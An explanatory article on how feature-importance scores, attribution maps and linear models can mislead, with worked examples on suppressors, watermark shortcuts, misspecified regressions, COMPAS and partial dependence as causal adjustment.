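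Terms that cancel like this also occur in fitted models. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions on 7,000 simulated cases. Two of the features were almost identical and unrelated to the outcome. The fitted model contained the term 0.36 · x1 − 0.36 · x2, which was close to zero on unpermuted cases, and the model explained 99.7% of the variance in test data. Both features nevertheless got a positive permutation importance. Linear regression therefore avoids this problem only if its coefficients are accurate, and near-copies make individual coefficients very hard to estimate. LOCO and conditional permutation importance correctly gave the two features no importance.

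From the bike-rental forest's LOCO scores, Ewald and colleagues conclude that the weather, month, wind speed and day of the week add information about rentals, as season and temperature do. By contrast, a high permutation importance does not even show that a feature is associated with rentals.

Hooker and Mentch found a sharper disagreement in the hourly version of the same data. Temperature had a high score on the forest's built-in permutation measure, but was quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. An analyst who kept only the features with high built-in scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the data also include how warm it feels, which is nearly a copy of temperature, so a new forest can use that feature instead.

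### Noise features at the top of the ranking

Impurity decrease can also rank irrelevant features above the real ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated the outcome

Y = X1 + X2 + ε

together with three noise features, X3, X4 and X5, which do not appear in the equation. All five features and ε had variance 1. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair of features had a correlation of 0.8. On average over 1,000 simulated data sets, random forests gave all three noise features a higher impurity decrease than X1 and X2.

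This result follows from the covariances. The covariance with Y is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for X1 and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for X3. Y has a variance of 4, so X1 alone explains 1.5²/4 = 56% of the variance in Y and X3 alone explains 64%. Each noise feature is a better single predictor than either real feature because it is strongly correlated with both, and trees choose their splits one feature at a time. Later splits do little to correct this, because the three noise features together explain 98% of the variance in X1 + X2. When every pair had a correlation of 0.8, the covariance of X1 with Y rose to 1.8, and the real features ranked first again.

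Fröhlich and colleagues propose weighting the cases before each split so that the feature being considered is no longer correlated with the others. In the weighted data, X3 has no association with X1 or X2, and therefore none with Y. The method adapts inverse propensity weighting, which adjusts for confounders when estimating causal effects. Strong weights leave the tree with a small effective sample, so the analyst has to give up some accuracy to get better importance scores. In simulations, however, the scores improved consistently while accuracy on familiar data stayed about the same.

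### Keeping the shuffled cases realistic

Conditional permutation avoids most impossible cases, but the analyst has to estimate how each feature depends on the others. One version shuffles a feature only within groups of similar cases. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* notes that with many features, these groups have to be wide to contain enough cases, so the model can still have to extrapolate a lot on the shuffled data.

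Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three alternatives:

- **Shuffled residuals.** The analyst converts each feature to normal scores, which are the values that a standard normal variable would have at the same ranks. A regression then predicts the feature from the others, and the analyst shuffles only the residuals before converting back. The conversion keeps every new value within the feature's observed range.
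- **Knockoffs.** The analyst makes the same conversion but replaces the feature with its knockoff, an artificial counterpart.
- **Local effects.** The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals and compares the predictions at the two ends of the interval that contains each case. This keeps the test points close to the data.

Shuffled residuals and knockoffs provably reproduce the distribution of the data if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning their normal scores are jointly normal. Real data may not meet this condition.

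Borgonovo and colleagues tested the methods on Hooker and Mentch's ten features. Raising the correlation between x1 and x2 from 0 to 0.9 lowers their correct conditional importance from 0.17 to 0.03. Shuffled residuals and knockoffs came close to the correct values for linear regressions and neural networks but were less reliable for random forests. One of the two scores based on local effects was far from the correct values, and the other gave x1 and x2 the importance they would have had if they were independent. The results also depended on the interval width.

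The Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas with 13 features, show how large extrapolation errors can become. A regression with pairwise interactions explained about 92% of the variance in house values in test data. The share of land zoned for large plots had an ordinary permutation importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so shuffling this feature made the model much worse than one that always predicts the average. When residuals were shuffled instead, the importance fell to 0.72.

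Extrapolation also distorted SHAP values. For one entry with a predicted value of 6.0, Borgonovo and colleagues found that the property-tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation had used artificial cases, including one with a predicted value of about −1,000. Extrapolation had little effect on the scores of a random forest trained on the same data. This is probably because a forest averages outcomes in its training data and so cannot predict values outside their range, whereas a regression that multiplies features together can.

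The remedies can disagree. For the zoning feature, knockoffs gave an importance of 54, about 75 times the result with shuffled residuals. The remedies also change what importance measures. Hooker and Mentch tested conditional permutation and three methods that train a new model, and all four made the correlated features x1 and x2 look less important than uncorrelated features with the same coefficient. As Raskutti and colleagues saw with LOCO, two near-copies can both look unimportant even if the model needs one of them. To check this, the analyst has to remove both together and retrain the model.

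Relative feature importance, which Burk and colleagues include in their software, is a compromise between ordinary and conditional permutation importance. The analyst chooses a set of other features, and the shuffled feature's new values keep their relation to that set only. An empty set gives ordinary permutation importance, and including all other features gives conditional permutation importance. An analyst could use it to measure what temperature adds beyond season, whatever else is in the model.

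### Features that cancel noise

Some features improve predictions without being associated with the outcome. Suppose a beekeeper wants to know how much honey is in each jar. The weight of the full jar is x1 = y + d, where y is the weight of the honey and d that of the glass, and a label gives the weight of the glass, x2 = d. If heavy jars contain no more honey on average than light ones, x2 is unrelated to y. But the best model is

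f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 = y

The irrelevant feature has as large a weight as the informative one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses an equivalent example, which Haufe and other researchers introduced in 2014. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor.

Let honey have variance 1 and glass variance 9. The features then have these scores:

| Score | Full jar x1 | Glass x2 |
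|---|---|---|
| Weight in the best model | 1 | −1 |
| Marginal importance | 0.1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 20 | 18 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 1.8 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of explained variance | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Only the marginal importance of the glass is zero. Conditional permutation does not solve the problem, because the high score comes from the glass's weight improving the prediction once we know the weight of the full jar, not from impossible cases.

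A suppressor needs to be correlated with the noise, but doesn't have to equal it. If the noise in x1 has standard deviation s₁, the suppressor has standard deviation s₂, and their correlation is c, the best linear model gives the suppressor −c · s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative feature. The suppressor therefore gets the larger weight in absolute value whenever |c| · s₁/s₂ is greater than 1.

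In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of a patient's blood pressure that is due to age. Age then appears important, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that older patients are at higher risk. Similarly, a hiring model may use an applicant's sex only to remove its influence from another feature. Deleting sex from the data could then make the predictions depend more on sex.

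Haufe and colleagues argue that a non-zero importance should imply an association between the feature and the outcome. Permutation importance, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other popular methods do not meet this requirement. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounded features. The distinction matters because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, while removing a confounded feature may help the model in a new setting.

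Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on the question. It makes sense for someone who wants to learn which features are related to a disease. But an engineer who wants to know which measurements the model needs should be told about the glass, and LOCO correctly gives it a high score. The requirement would also exclude features that matter only in combination, such as the two coins in the XOR example. The scores don't support a causal conclusion in either case, since pouring the honey into a heavier jar changes both x1 and x2 but not the amount of honey.

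Faithfulness tests, the usual check on attribution methods, do not reveal the problem. Researchers remove or scramble the features with the highest importance and see whether the model's performance falls. Removing a suppressor lowers performance, so a method that gives suppressors high importance passes the test.

One remedy for linear models, the Pattern method, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the honey example, the output is y, which has a covariance of 1 with x1 and 0 with x2, so the glass gets no importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single predictions of flexible models. Its method first approximates the flexible model near one case with a linear model, then converts the linear model's weights in a similar way. On artificial images where the researchers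 knew which pixels were informative, it gave less importance to irrelevant features than other methods did.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Attribution maps of images can mislead for yet another reason. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe tested whether such maps reveal what a model has learned. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and placed the same translucent watermark near the top of some of them. They trained neural networks in three settings:

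- **Confounded:** 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the animal.
- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it contained no information about the animal.
- **No watermark:** none of the training images had it.

The researchers trained 25 networks per setting and tested each on new images from all three settings. The table shows the average AUROC:

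| Training setting | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks from the confounded setting had learned a shortcut. Their AUROC was highest, at 0.92, when the watermark still predicted the animal, and fell to 0.79 when it no longer did. The networks from the balanced setting did equally well on all three tests.

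Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides a prediction among the pixels by working backwards through the network's layers. For each test image, they made one copy with the watermark and one without. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. If the importance maps reflected what a network had learned, this ratio should be much higher for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

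Instead, the ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it in all three settings. The next table shows how much of the ratio's variation is explained by whether the test image had the watermark and by whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting. The last row is for a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

| Method | Watermark in the test image | Confounded or balanced training |
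|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% |

The watermark received slightly more importance in networks trained in the confounded setting than in those trained in the balanced one. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to help someone looking at a single map. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained on data without watermarks.

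Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to visible structure such as bright areas and sharp edges. To separate brightness from edges, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. This did not change the pictures, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. The same happened with integrated gradients for networks trained on watermarked images. This fits the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies the average slope by the distance between the pixel and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a pixel coded as 0 always gets zero importance.

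A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUROC of networks that had learned to associate dark images with animals fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the association disappeared. For four of the five methods, the importance of lightness again depended mostly on how light the test image was. Only deconvolution differed, giving extra importance to altered lightness only in networks that had learned the association.

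The study is limited because it used one standard network design and each method's default settings. It also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, which might have helped separate the experimental conditions. Some of the importance assigned to the watermark was justified, since networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked images (0.87 and 0.85 instead of 0.90). But the watermark affected their predictions as an unfamiliar disturbance, not because they had learned to associate it with dogs.

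### Can attribution maps find shortcuts?

The best-known case for using attribution maps to find shortcuts also involves a watermark. In 2019, Lapuschkin and other researchers applied LRP to a Fisher vector classifier (an older kind of image model) that recognised horses. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was common in the horse pictures, and many researchers took this as proof that the method reveals shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines a network that classified faces as smiling or not, and likewise treats heatmaps that highlight a watermark as clear evidence that the network exploited it. Both conclusions may be correct, but the maps alone are weak evidence for them, because maps of Clark and colleagues' networks highlighted the watermark whether or not it had predicted the class in training.

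Researchers can use a map to choose what to test, then gather evidence by experimenting on the inputs. DeGrave and colleagues did this with their X-ray models by swapping the letters between images and measuring how the predictions changed.

Maps can also miss a shortcut completely. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images and mistook many sheep without the patch for cows. A map for one of these misclassified images cannot highlight the patch, because the image does not contain it. Finding the cause requires methods that trace a prediction back to the training images.

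In an earlier criticism of attribution methods, researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones and found that certain attribution maps hardly changed. They concluded that these maps did not depend on what the network had learned. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied that maps of pure noise would score best on this test, because noise never resembles the original map. They also showed that a good map should stay partly the same, since the lower layers remain intact and still ignore the same parts of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly on the randomisation test but beat several gradient-based methods when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

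This reply does not settle the watermark question. Clark and colleagues compared fully trained networks, so the objections to random weights do not apply. The covering test that Binder and colleagues prefer is a faithfulness test. It shows whether the prediction depends on an area, not whether that area is informative about the outcome.

Other studies report more success from combining many maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions within meaningful segments of images, such as objects, and reports that this detects shortcuts even when they occur in few images. The watermark results suggest also testing the method on a model that does not use the shortcut, to see whether the same segments stand out.

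Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) make a comparison of this kind in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise blonde hair, using 10,000 photographs in which almost all blonde people were women and almost all others were men. They trained a second network for the same task on more balanced data, and a third to recognise a person's sex. For each network, they ranked the regions of the image by their typical attribution. They then measured how closely the first network's ranking matched the sex classifier's, after removing what the second network's ranking could explain.

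The resulting correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 across photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, and they fell as the researchers added more exceptions to the training data. The method probably works better than reading single maps because all three networks see the same test images. Bright areas and sharp edges affect all three rankings, so the comparison removes much of their influence. But the analyst has to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, and needs labels for it to train the other two networks.

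## Is a model with a simpler form easier to interpret?

Importance scores for flexible models are easy to misread, so people often recommend a linear model when the aim is understanding. A linear regression doesn't need importance scores, because each coefficient is the amount the prediction changes when one feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same.

That reading always describes the model correctly, but it describes the data correctly only if the relation in the data is also linear. Otherwise the regression is misspecified, meaning that the form it can take does not match the true relation.

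### The best straight line through a curve

Least squares gives a definite answer even when the truth is curved. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, call it the best linear approximation, the linear function with the smallest mean squared error over the population that the data came from. With one feature, its slope is

b = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

The line that best predicts Y is also the line that is closest, on average across the cases, to the conditional mean E[Y | X]. Regions with many cases count for more in that average, so the slope depends on where the data lie.

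Take Y = X² with no noise, and let X be uniform between 0 and 1. The means of X, X² and X³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the covariance is 1/4 − 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/12. The variance of X is also 1/12, and the slope is 1. The same calculation for other ranges gives different slopes for the same curve:

| Range of X | Slope of the best line |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 |

In the last row, X determines Y completely, yet its coefficient is zero.

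Berk and colleagues show that these slopes can be interpreted as averages. Each is the average slope of the lines through all pairs of cases, with more weight on pairs that are farther apart in X. For Y = X², the line through the cases x and x′ has slope x + x′, which averages 1 on the first range and 3 on the second. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, describes a related theorem from 1996, in which the slope is a weighted average of the curve's steepness at each point. The weights are largest at the mean of X and fall to zero at the ends of its range. If X is independent of everything else that affects Y, the slope is an average causal effect, though it may describe few individual cases.

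A straight line often approximates a curve well enough over a narrow range. For Y = X² with X between 1 and 1.1, the best line is never off by more than 0.002. *How useful is a wrong model?* (2026) argues that a linear model is often sufficient for some or even most cases in a sample, but that ignoring the poor fit elsewhere undermines the usual statistical guarantees, such as control of false positives.

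### Different slopes from the same curve

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves that a linear model's coefficients depend on the distribution of the features if and only if the conditional mean is not linear. So when it is not linear, two studies that use the same features, outcome and model can get different coefficients, even if the relation between features and outcome is the same in both populations and neither study has made a calculation error.

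Berk and colleagues describe how fitting straight lines to a curved relationship could mislead a study of income and education. Suppose income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education. An analyst who fits straight lines will find a different slope for each group and may conclude that employers reward education differently by sex. If the curve is Y = X², a line fitted to a group with X between 0 and 1 would have a slope of 1, and a line fitted to a group with X between 1 and 2 would have a slope of 3. Randomised trials of a subsidy for higher education can mislead in the same way if people in one town start with more schooling than people in another.

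A plot of the data would show the curve if there were only one feature. Buja and colleagues warn that with many features, the differences between studies can become almost impossible to diagnose, especially if each study reports only summaries of single features.

A coefficient near zero can also hide two opposite relations. Buja and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The share of minority residents had a coefficient of 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.17, so it seemed not to matter. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) refits the regression several times, each time giving more weight to tracts near a different minority share. The coefficient was negative among tracts with few minority residents and positive among tracts with many.

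This reweighting is a practical test for misspecification. If the coefficient changes as the weights move along the feature's range, no single coefficient describes the whole range. A stable coefficient suggests that the model is well specified but doesn't prove it, since the weights might have missed a region where the relation curves.

Misspecification also affects significance tests. When the true relation is curved, the fitted line changes from sample to sample, even if the outcome has no noise. The usual formula for standard errors ignores this variation. In the Los Angeles data, the share of industrial land had a t-value of 2.8 by the usual formula, which most researchers would report as significant. Two methods that do not assume a linear relation or constant noise gave t-values of about 1.5 and 1.6.

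### How a limited form creates importance

A linear model can misdescribe how a feature relates to the outcome. It can also give weight to a feature that has no relation to the outcome once the other features are known.

Let Z and e be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = Z² + e

Y = Z²

Z determines the outcome, and X has no effect on it. Someone who knows Z can predict Y perfectly and gains nothing from X. But a regression that is linear in Z and X can't use Z, because Z² is equally large for positive and negative values of Z, and so has no linear relation with it. X does have a linear relation with Z². The variance of Z² is 2 and that of X is 3, so the coefficient of X is 2/3, and the best linear prediction is

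1/3 + 0 · Z + 2/3 · X

This formula is short and completely transparent, and it reverses the roles of the two features. Permutation importance reverses them too:

| Model | Importance of Z | Importance of X |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear model | 0 | 2.67 |
| Best flexible model | 4 | 0 |

More data would only make the estimate of 2/3 more precise. If X had a real effect of −0.5 on the outcome, so that Y = Z² − 0.5 · X, the linear coefficient would be 2/3 − 0.5 ≈ 0.17, which has the wrong sign.

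Kunievsky gives a general formula for this error. Let m(Z) be the average of X for cases with a given Z, and let Δ(Z) be the part of m(Z) that no linear function of Z can capture. The coefficient of X is then

b = [Cov(Y, X − m(Z)) + Cov(Y, Δ(Z))] / [Var(X − m(Z)) + Var(Δ(Z))]

The first term in the numerator reflects how the expected outcome changes with X when Z stays the same. The second is misspecification bias. In the example, m(Z) is Z² and Δ(Z) is Z² − 1, so the coefficient is (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, and all of it is bias because the first term is zero.

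The bias disappears if either of the two relations with Z is linear:

| Feature X | Outcome Y | Linear coefficient of X |
|---|---|---|
| Z² + e | Z² | 2/3 |
| Z + e | Z² | 0 |
| Z² + e | Z | 0 |

Kunievsky concludes that researchers should pay more attention to how the feature of interest depends on the control variables than to how the outcome depends on them. If the feature depends linearly on the controls, its coefficient is a weighted average of its association with the outcome at fixed values of the controls, however the outcome depends on them. This fits Berk and colleagues' result that, in randomised experiments, a linear model can have entirely the wrong form and still estimate the average effect of a treatment correctly. Random assignment makes the treatment independent of the controls, so m(Z) is constant and Δ(Z) is zero. In observational data, the analyst has to model at least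 one of the two relations correctly.

Raskutti and colleagues give an example of a feature that is redundant for a flexible model but essential for a linear one. Let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, let X2 = X1², and let Y = X1². X2 contains no information beyond X1, so a flexible model predicts Y equally well without it. A linear model with both features predicts Y perfectly, but one with only X1 explains none of the variance in Y. Leave-one-out importance for X2 is therefore zero among flexible models and maximal among linear ones.

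They included a noisy version of this case in their simulations. Three features affected the outcome through their squares, and each had a companion feature, equal to its square plus some noise, that had no effect of its own. The lasso assigned importance to the companions, while permutation importance and integrated gradients, applied to the true prediction function, assigned it to the three features that affected the outcome.

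An analyst who suspects a curve can add squared features to a linear model. In the first example, adding Z² reduces the coefficient of X to zero. But the analyst has to know which terms to add. A data set with 79 features has 79 squares and 3,081 products of two features, and the right curve may be neither a square nor a product. A flexible model fits such curves without the analyst having to specify the terms.

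Even with a perfect model, a Shapley value of explained variance would give X some credit, as it does other features the model never uses. Du and colleagues found the same result in a simulation where the unused feature had a curved relation to the cause but no linear correlation with it. Leave-one-out scores, by contrast, gave almost all the importance to the cause.

### Age and body mass index

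Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, tested how limiting a model's form affects variable importance when the features are realistic. They took the records of 14,407 people from a long-running American health study, with 79 features each, and replaced the real outcome with a simulated one. This preserved the natural relations among the features and let the researchers know exactly which features determined the outcome.

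They chose age, which had a nearly linear relation with mortality in the real data, and body mass index (BMI), which had a U-shaped one. The simulated log-odds of death were

age term + (1 − p) · (straight line in BMI) + p · (U-shaped curve in BMI)

The age term was linear and ran from −2 to 2. Both BMI terms ran from −1 to 1, so age was always the main risk factor. Lundberg and colleagues created 11 data sets by increasing p, which set the amount of curvature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At p = 0 the whole relation was linear, and at p = 1 the risk was lowest at the average BMI and rose on both sides.

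On each data set, they trained boosted trees and a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. They used 64% of the people for training, 16% for tuning and 20% for testing. To measure false importance, they added up the absolute SHAP values of the 77 features that had no role in the outcome.

When the relation was linear or only slightly curved, the logistic regression predicted better than the trees. Its form was right or nearly right, while the trees had to approximate a smooth slope with many small steps. Beyond a certain amount of curvature, the trees predicted better.

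Even moderate curvature led the logistic regression to put weight on irrelevant features, and this weight grew as p increased. The trees relied on age and BMI at every value of p. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the trees are preferable even where the two models are equally accurate, because the trees' importance scores more closely match the process that generated the data.

The lasso was working as intended when it kept features other than age and BMI, because its penalty removes useless features and these are useful to a linear model. A logistic regression with only age and BMI was slightly less accurate than the one with all 79 features. Some of the other features have curved relations with age or BMI, so a weighted sum of them can partly replace the curved terms the model lacks, just as X replaced Z² above.

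The experiment favored the trees in some ways. The models learned from each person's exact simulated probability of death rather than a record of who died, so the outcome contained no noise to fit. With ordinary yes-or-no outcomes, the trees would probably also have given some weight to irrelevant features, as the boosted trees in the subscription simulation did to ad spending. The simulated outcome also had only two causes, and both were among the features. The result supports the claim that a flexible model can avoid one source of false importance, a wrong functional form, but not the broader claim that trees are easier to interpret.

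### A disputed risk score

The same problem may have affected a well-known argument about fairness. Courts and other parts of the American criminal justice system use COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica modelled the score as a linear function of age and concluded that it depended on race.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They found that COMPAS did not seem to be linear in age, although its creator had said it was. After they subtracted a curved age component, the remaining scores did not necessarily depend on race.

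A regression that fits a straight line to age can show a difference between groups that is due only to age. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 9 at age 20, 3 at age 40 and 3 at age 60. Half of group A are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. Both groups have an average age of 40, but the average score is 6 in group A and 3 in group B. A regression with a straight line for age and an indicator for group will estimate that belonging to group A adds 3 points. If the line could bend at age 40, the estimated group effect would be zero.

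Rudin and colleagues could not prove that COMPAS ignores race, because its formula is secret and their age component was a hypothesis about it. They also found that a simple model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. A score can therefore treat racial groups differently on average without using race, and knowing what the formula contains does not settle whether that is acceptable.

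### Confounding that a better form does not remove

In the Z² example and the BMI experiment, the data included every cause. The confounding arose because the model could not use those causes properly, so a flexible model could remove it.

If a cause is missing from the data, a better form does not help. Suppose nobody had recorded Z in the example above. The best prediction of Y from X alone would still rise with X, and X would explain at least two thirds of the variance in Y despite having no effect on Y. A flexible model might replace the straight line with a slightly more accurate curve, but X would keep its importance, as the dose of the useless drug did when illness on arrival was missing.

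An analyst can use this difference as a partial check. If a feature has a large coefficient in a linear model but adds nothing to a flexible one, the linear form probably produced the coefficient. If the feature matters in both, it may affect the outcome, share an unmeasured cause with it, or predict it for some other non-causal reason.

### The case for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make serious decisions about health or criminal justice should use a model that is interpretable in itself, rather than a black box with an explanation added afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case. It defines a black box as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for a person to understand, and expresses doubt that such a model is ever necessary for high-stakes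 decisions. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative.

The failures of permutation importance and attribution maps support this position. A transparent model can be understood without either, because its formula shows exactly how it makes each prediction. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, the model was secret, so outsiders had to guess the shape of one curve before they could discuss whether race played a role.

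Transparent models also don't have to be linear. A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

f(X) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₚ(Xₚ)

where each function is a smooth curve that the analyst can plot. In the example with Z² it would learn the curve for Z and give X no weight. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits the data, and can use operations such as logarithms and sines. So the objection from misspecification is mainly an objection to straight lines. It applies to a GAM only when features interact. If the outcome were the product of two independent standard normal variables, and X were that product plus some noise, the two causes would be useless to an additive model and X would get the credit.

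Linear models also have advantages. Berk and colleagues point out that analysts who keep changing a model until it fits can end up fitting noise, and that the usual tests are then no longer valid. Sometimes theory prescribes a particular form, or a feature has natural units that the analyst should not transform. Berk and colleagues therefore accept a linear approximation as long as nobody mistakes it for the true process, but they do not consider a best approximation enough to support causal claims from observational data.

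*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* tested both kinds of model on its simulated energy data, with 8,000 production batches for training and 8,000 for testing. Energy use depends on batch size and productivity. The number of workers, called "personnel", does not affect energy use but predicts it because it is linked to batch size.

The study then asked what energy use would be if every batch had a size of 300. The table shows the errors of the models that used all features, as a percentage of total energy use:

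| Model | Transparent? | Error on test data | Error on the what-if question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | Yes | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.7% | 41.5% |
| Symbolic regression | Yes | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| Neural network | No | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Boosted trees | No | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| Random forest | No | 7.8% | 8.7% |

The three transparent models were the most accurate on test data, which supports Rudin's view that a model can be transparent without being less accurate. On four other benchmark data sets, the GAM had a typical error of 24.3%, compared with 24.4% for boosted trees and 29.8% for linear regression.

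Transparency did not help with the what-if question. Both transparent and flexible models relied on personnel, even though batch size was one of their features. The symbolic regression equation contained only productivity and personnel, so setting the batch size to 300 did not change its predictions, which explains its error of 42%. A linear regression that followed the true causal graph had an error of 6.2%, lower than any model in the table, although it predicted the test data worse than most of them.

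The formula has one advantage here, because an engineer who knows that larger batches need more energy can see at once that batch size is missing from it. The boosted trees' feature ranking would be harder to fault, because it put batch size first, productivity second and personnel third.

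## When does a model's response to a feature equal its causal effect?

To answer its what-if question, the energy study set the batch size to 300 for every batch and compared the models' predictions. The average of a model's predictions at a given size is its partial dependence on batch size, and repeating the calculation for other sizes gives a curve. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, distinguishes using such a curve to explain the model from using it to explain the world. Explaining the model requires no assumption about confounding, because changing only the batch size changes the average prediction by the amount the curve shows. The curve also shows the causal effect of batch size in the world if several assumptions hold.

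### Two identical formulas

Zhao and Hastie noticed that partial dependence has the same formula as back-door adjustment, which Pearl developed in the 1990s to calculate the effects of interventions from observational data. For a feature X and all other features Z, the two formulas are:

Partial dependence at x = Σ f(x, z) · P(Z = z)

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

Both sums run over all values z. The weights P(Z = z) are the same in both, namely how common each combination of the other features is in the whole population. The remaining terms are the model's prediction f(x, z) and the true conditional mean E[Y | X = x, Z = z], which a good model approximates. The ordinary average among cases with X = x uses different weights:

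E[Y | X = x] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X = x)

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give an example with 700 patients, half of whom took a drug:

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 87 | 93% | 270 | 87% |
| Women | 263 | 73% | 80 | 69% |

The drug helped both men and women, but the overall recovery rates make it look harmful: 78% for people who took it and 83% for those who didn't. This is because most of the people who took it were women, who recovered less often than men whether or not they took the drug.

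A flexible model trained on drug use and sex would learn the four recovery rates in the table. To get its partial dependence, we set all 357 men and 343 women to "took the drug" and average the predictions, which gives 83.2%. Setting everyone to "did not take it" gives 78.2%. The difference is 5 percentage points, and the back-door formula gives the same value for the drug's effect.

The formula works because giving everyone the drug leaves two things unchanged. The shares of men and women stay the same, since the drug does not affect anyone's sex. Men who take the drug also recover at the same rate whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it, and the same is true of women. The average outcome after the intervention is therefore the average of the two groups' recovery rates on the drug, weighted by group size.

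### What the causal reading requires

**The model must be close to the conditional mean.** If it is wrong, its partial dependence can be wrong too. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that when an analyst calculates partial dependence on held-out cases, the bias of the estimate at a feature value x equals the model's bias at x, averaged over the other features. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out. But the average includes combinations of feature values that rarely occur, and ordinary test accuracy barely reflects the model's errors on these combinations.

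Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show how a flexible model can get even the direction wrong. In their simulation, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

For a given level of funding, higher parental income lowers the salary, but a random forest's partial dependence plot showed predicted salary rising with income. This is probably because income explains about 99% of the variance in funding, so the forest could use income as a stand-in for funding, much as the subscription model used ad spending.

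Comparing several models can expose such errors. When Zhao and Hastie studied how acceleration affects fuel economy in 398 car models, three flexible models produced curves with different shapes. The only result common to all three was that the effect was small.

**The other features must not be effects of X.** Partial dependence holds the other features fixed, so it leaves out any effect that passes through them. In the salary simulation, raising parental income from 0.5 to 1 raises the average salary by 1, because the extra funding adds 1.75 and the direct effect subtracts 0.75. A perfect model's partial dependence would show only the fall of 0.75. Adjusting for features that the outcome affects also causes bias, though Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) note in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* that it does no harm if X has no effect on the outcome.

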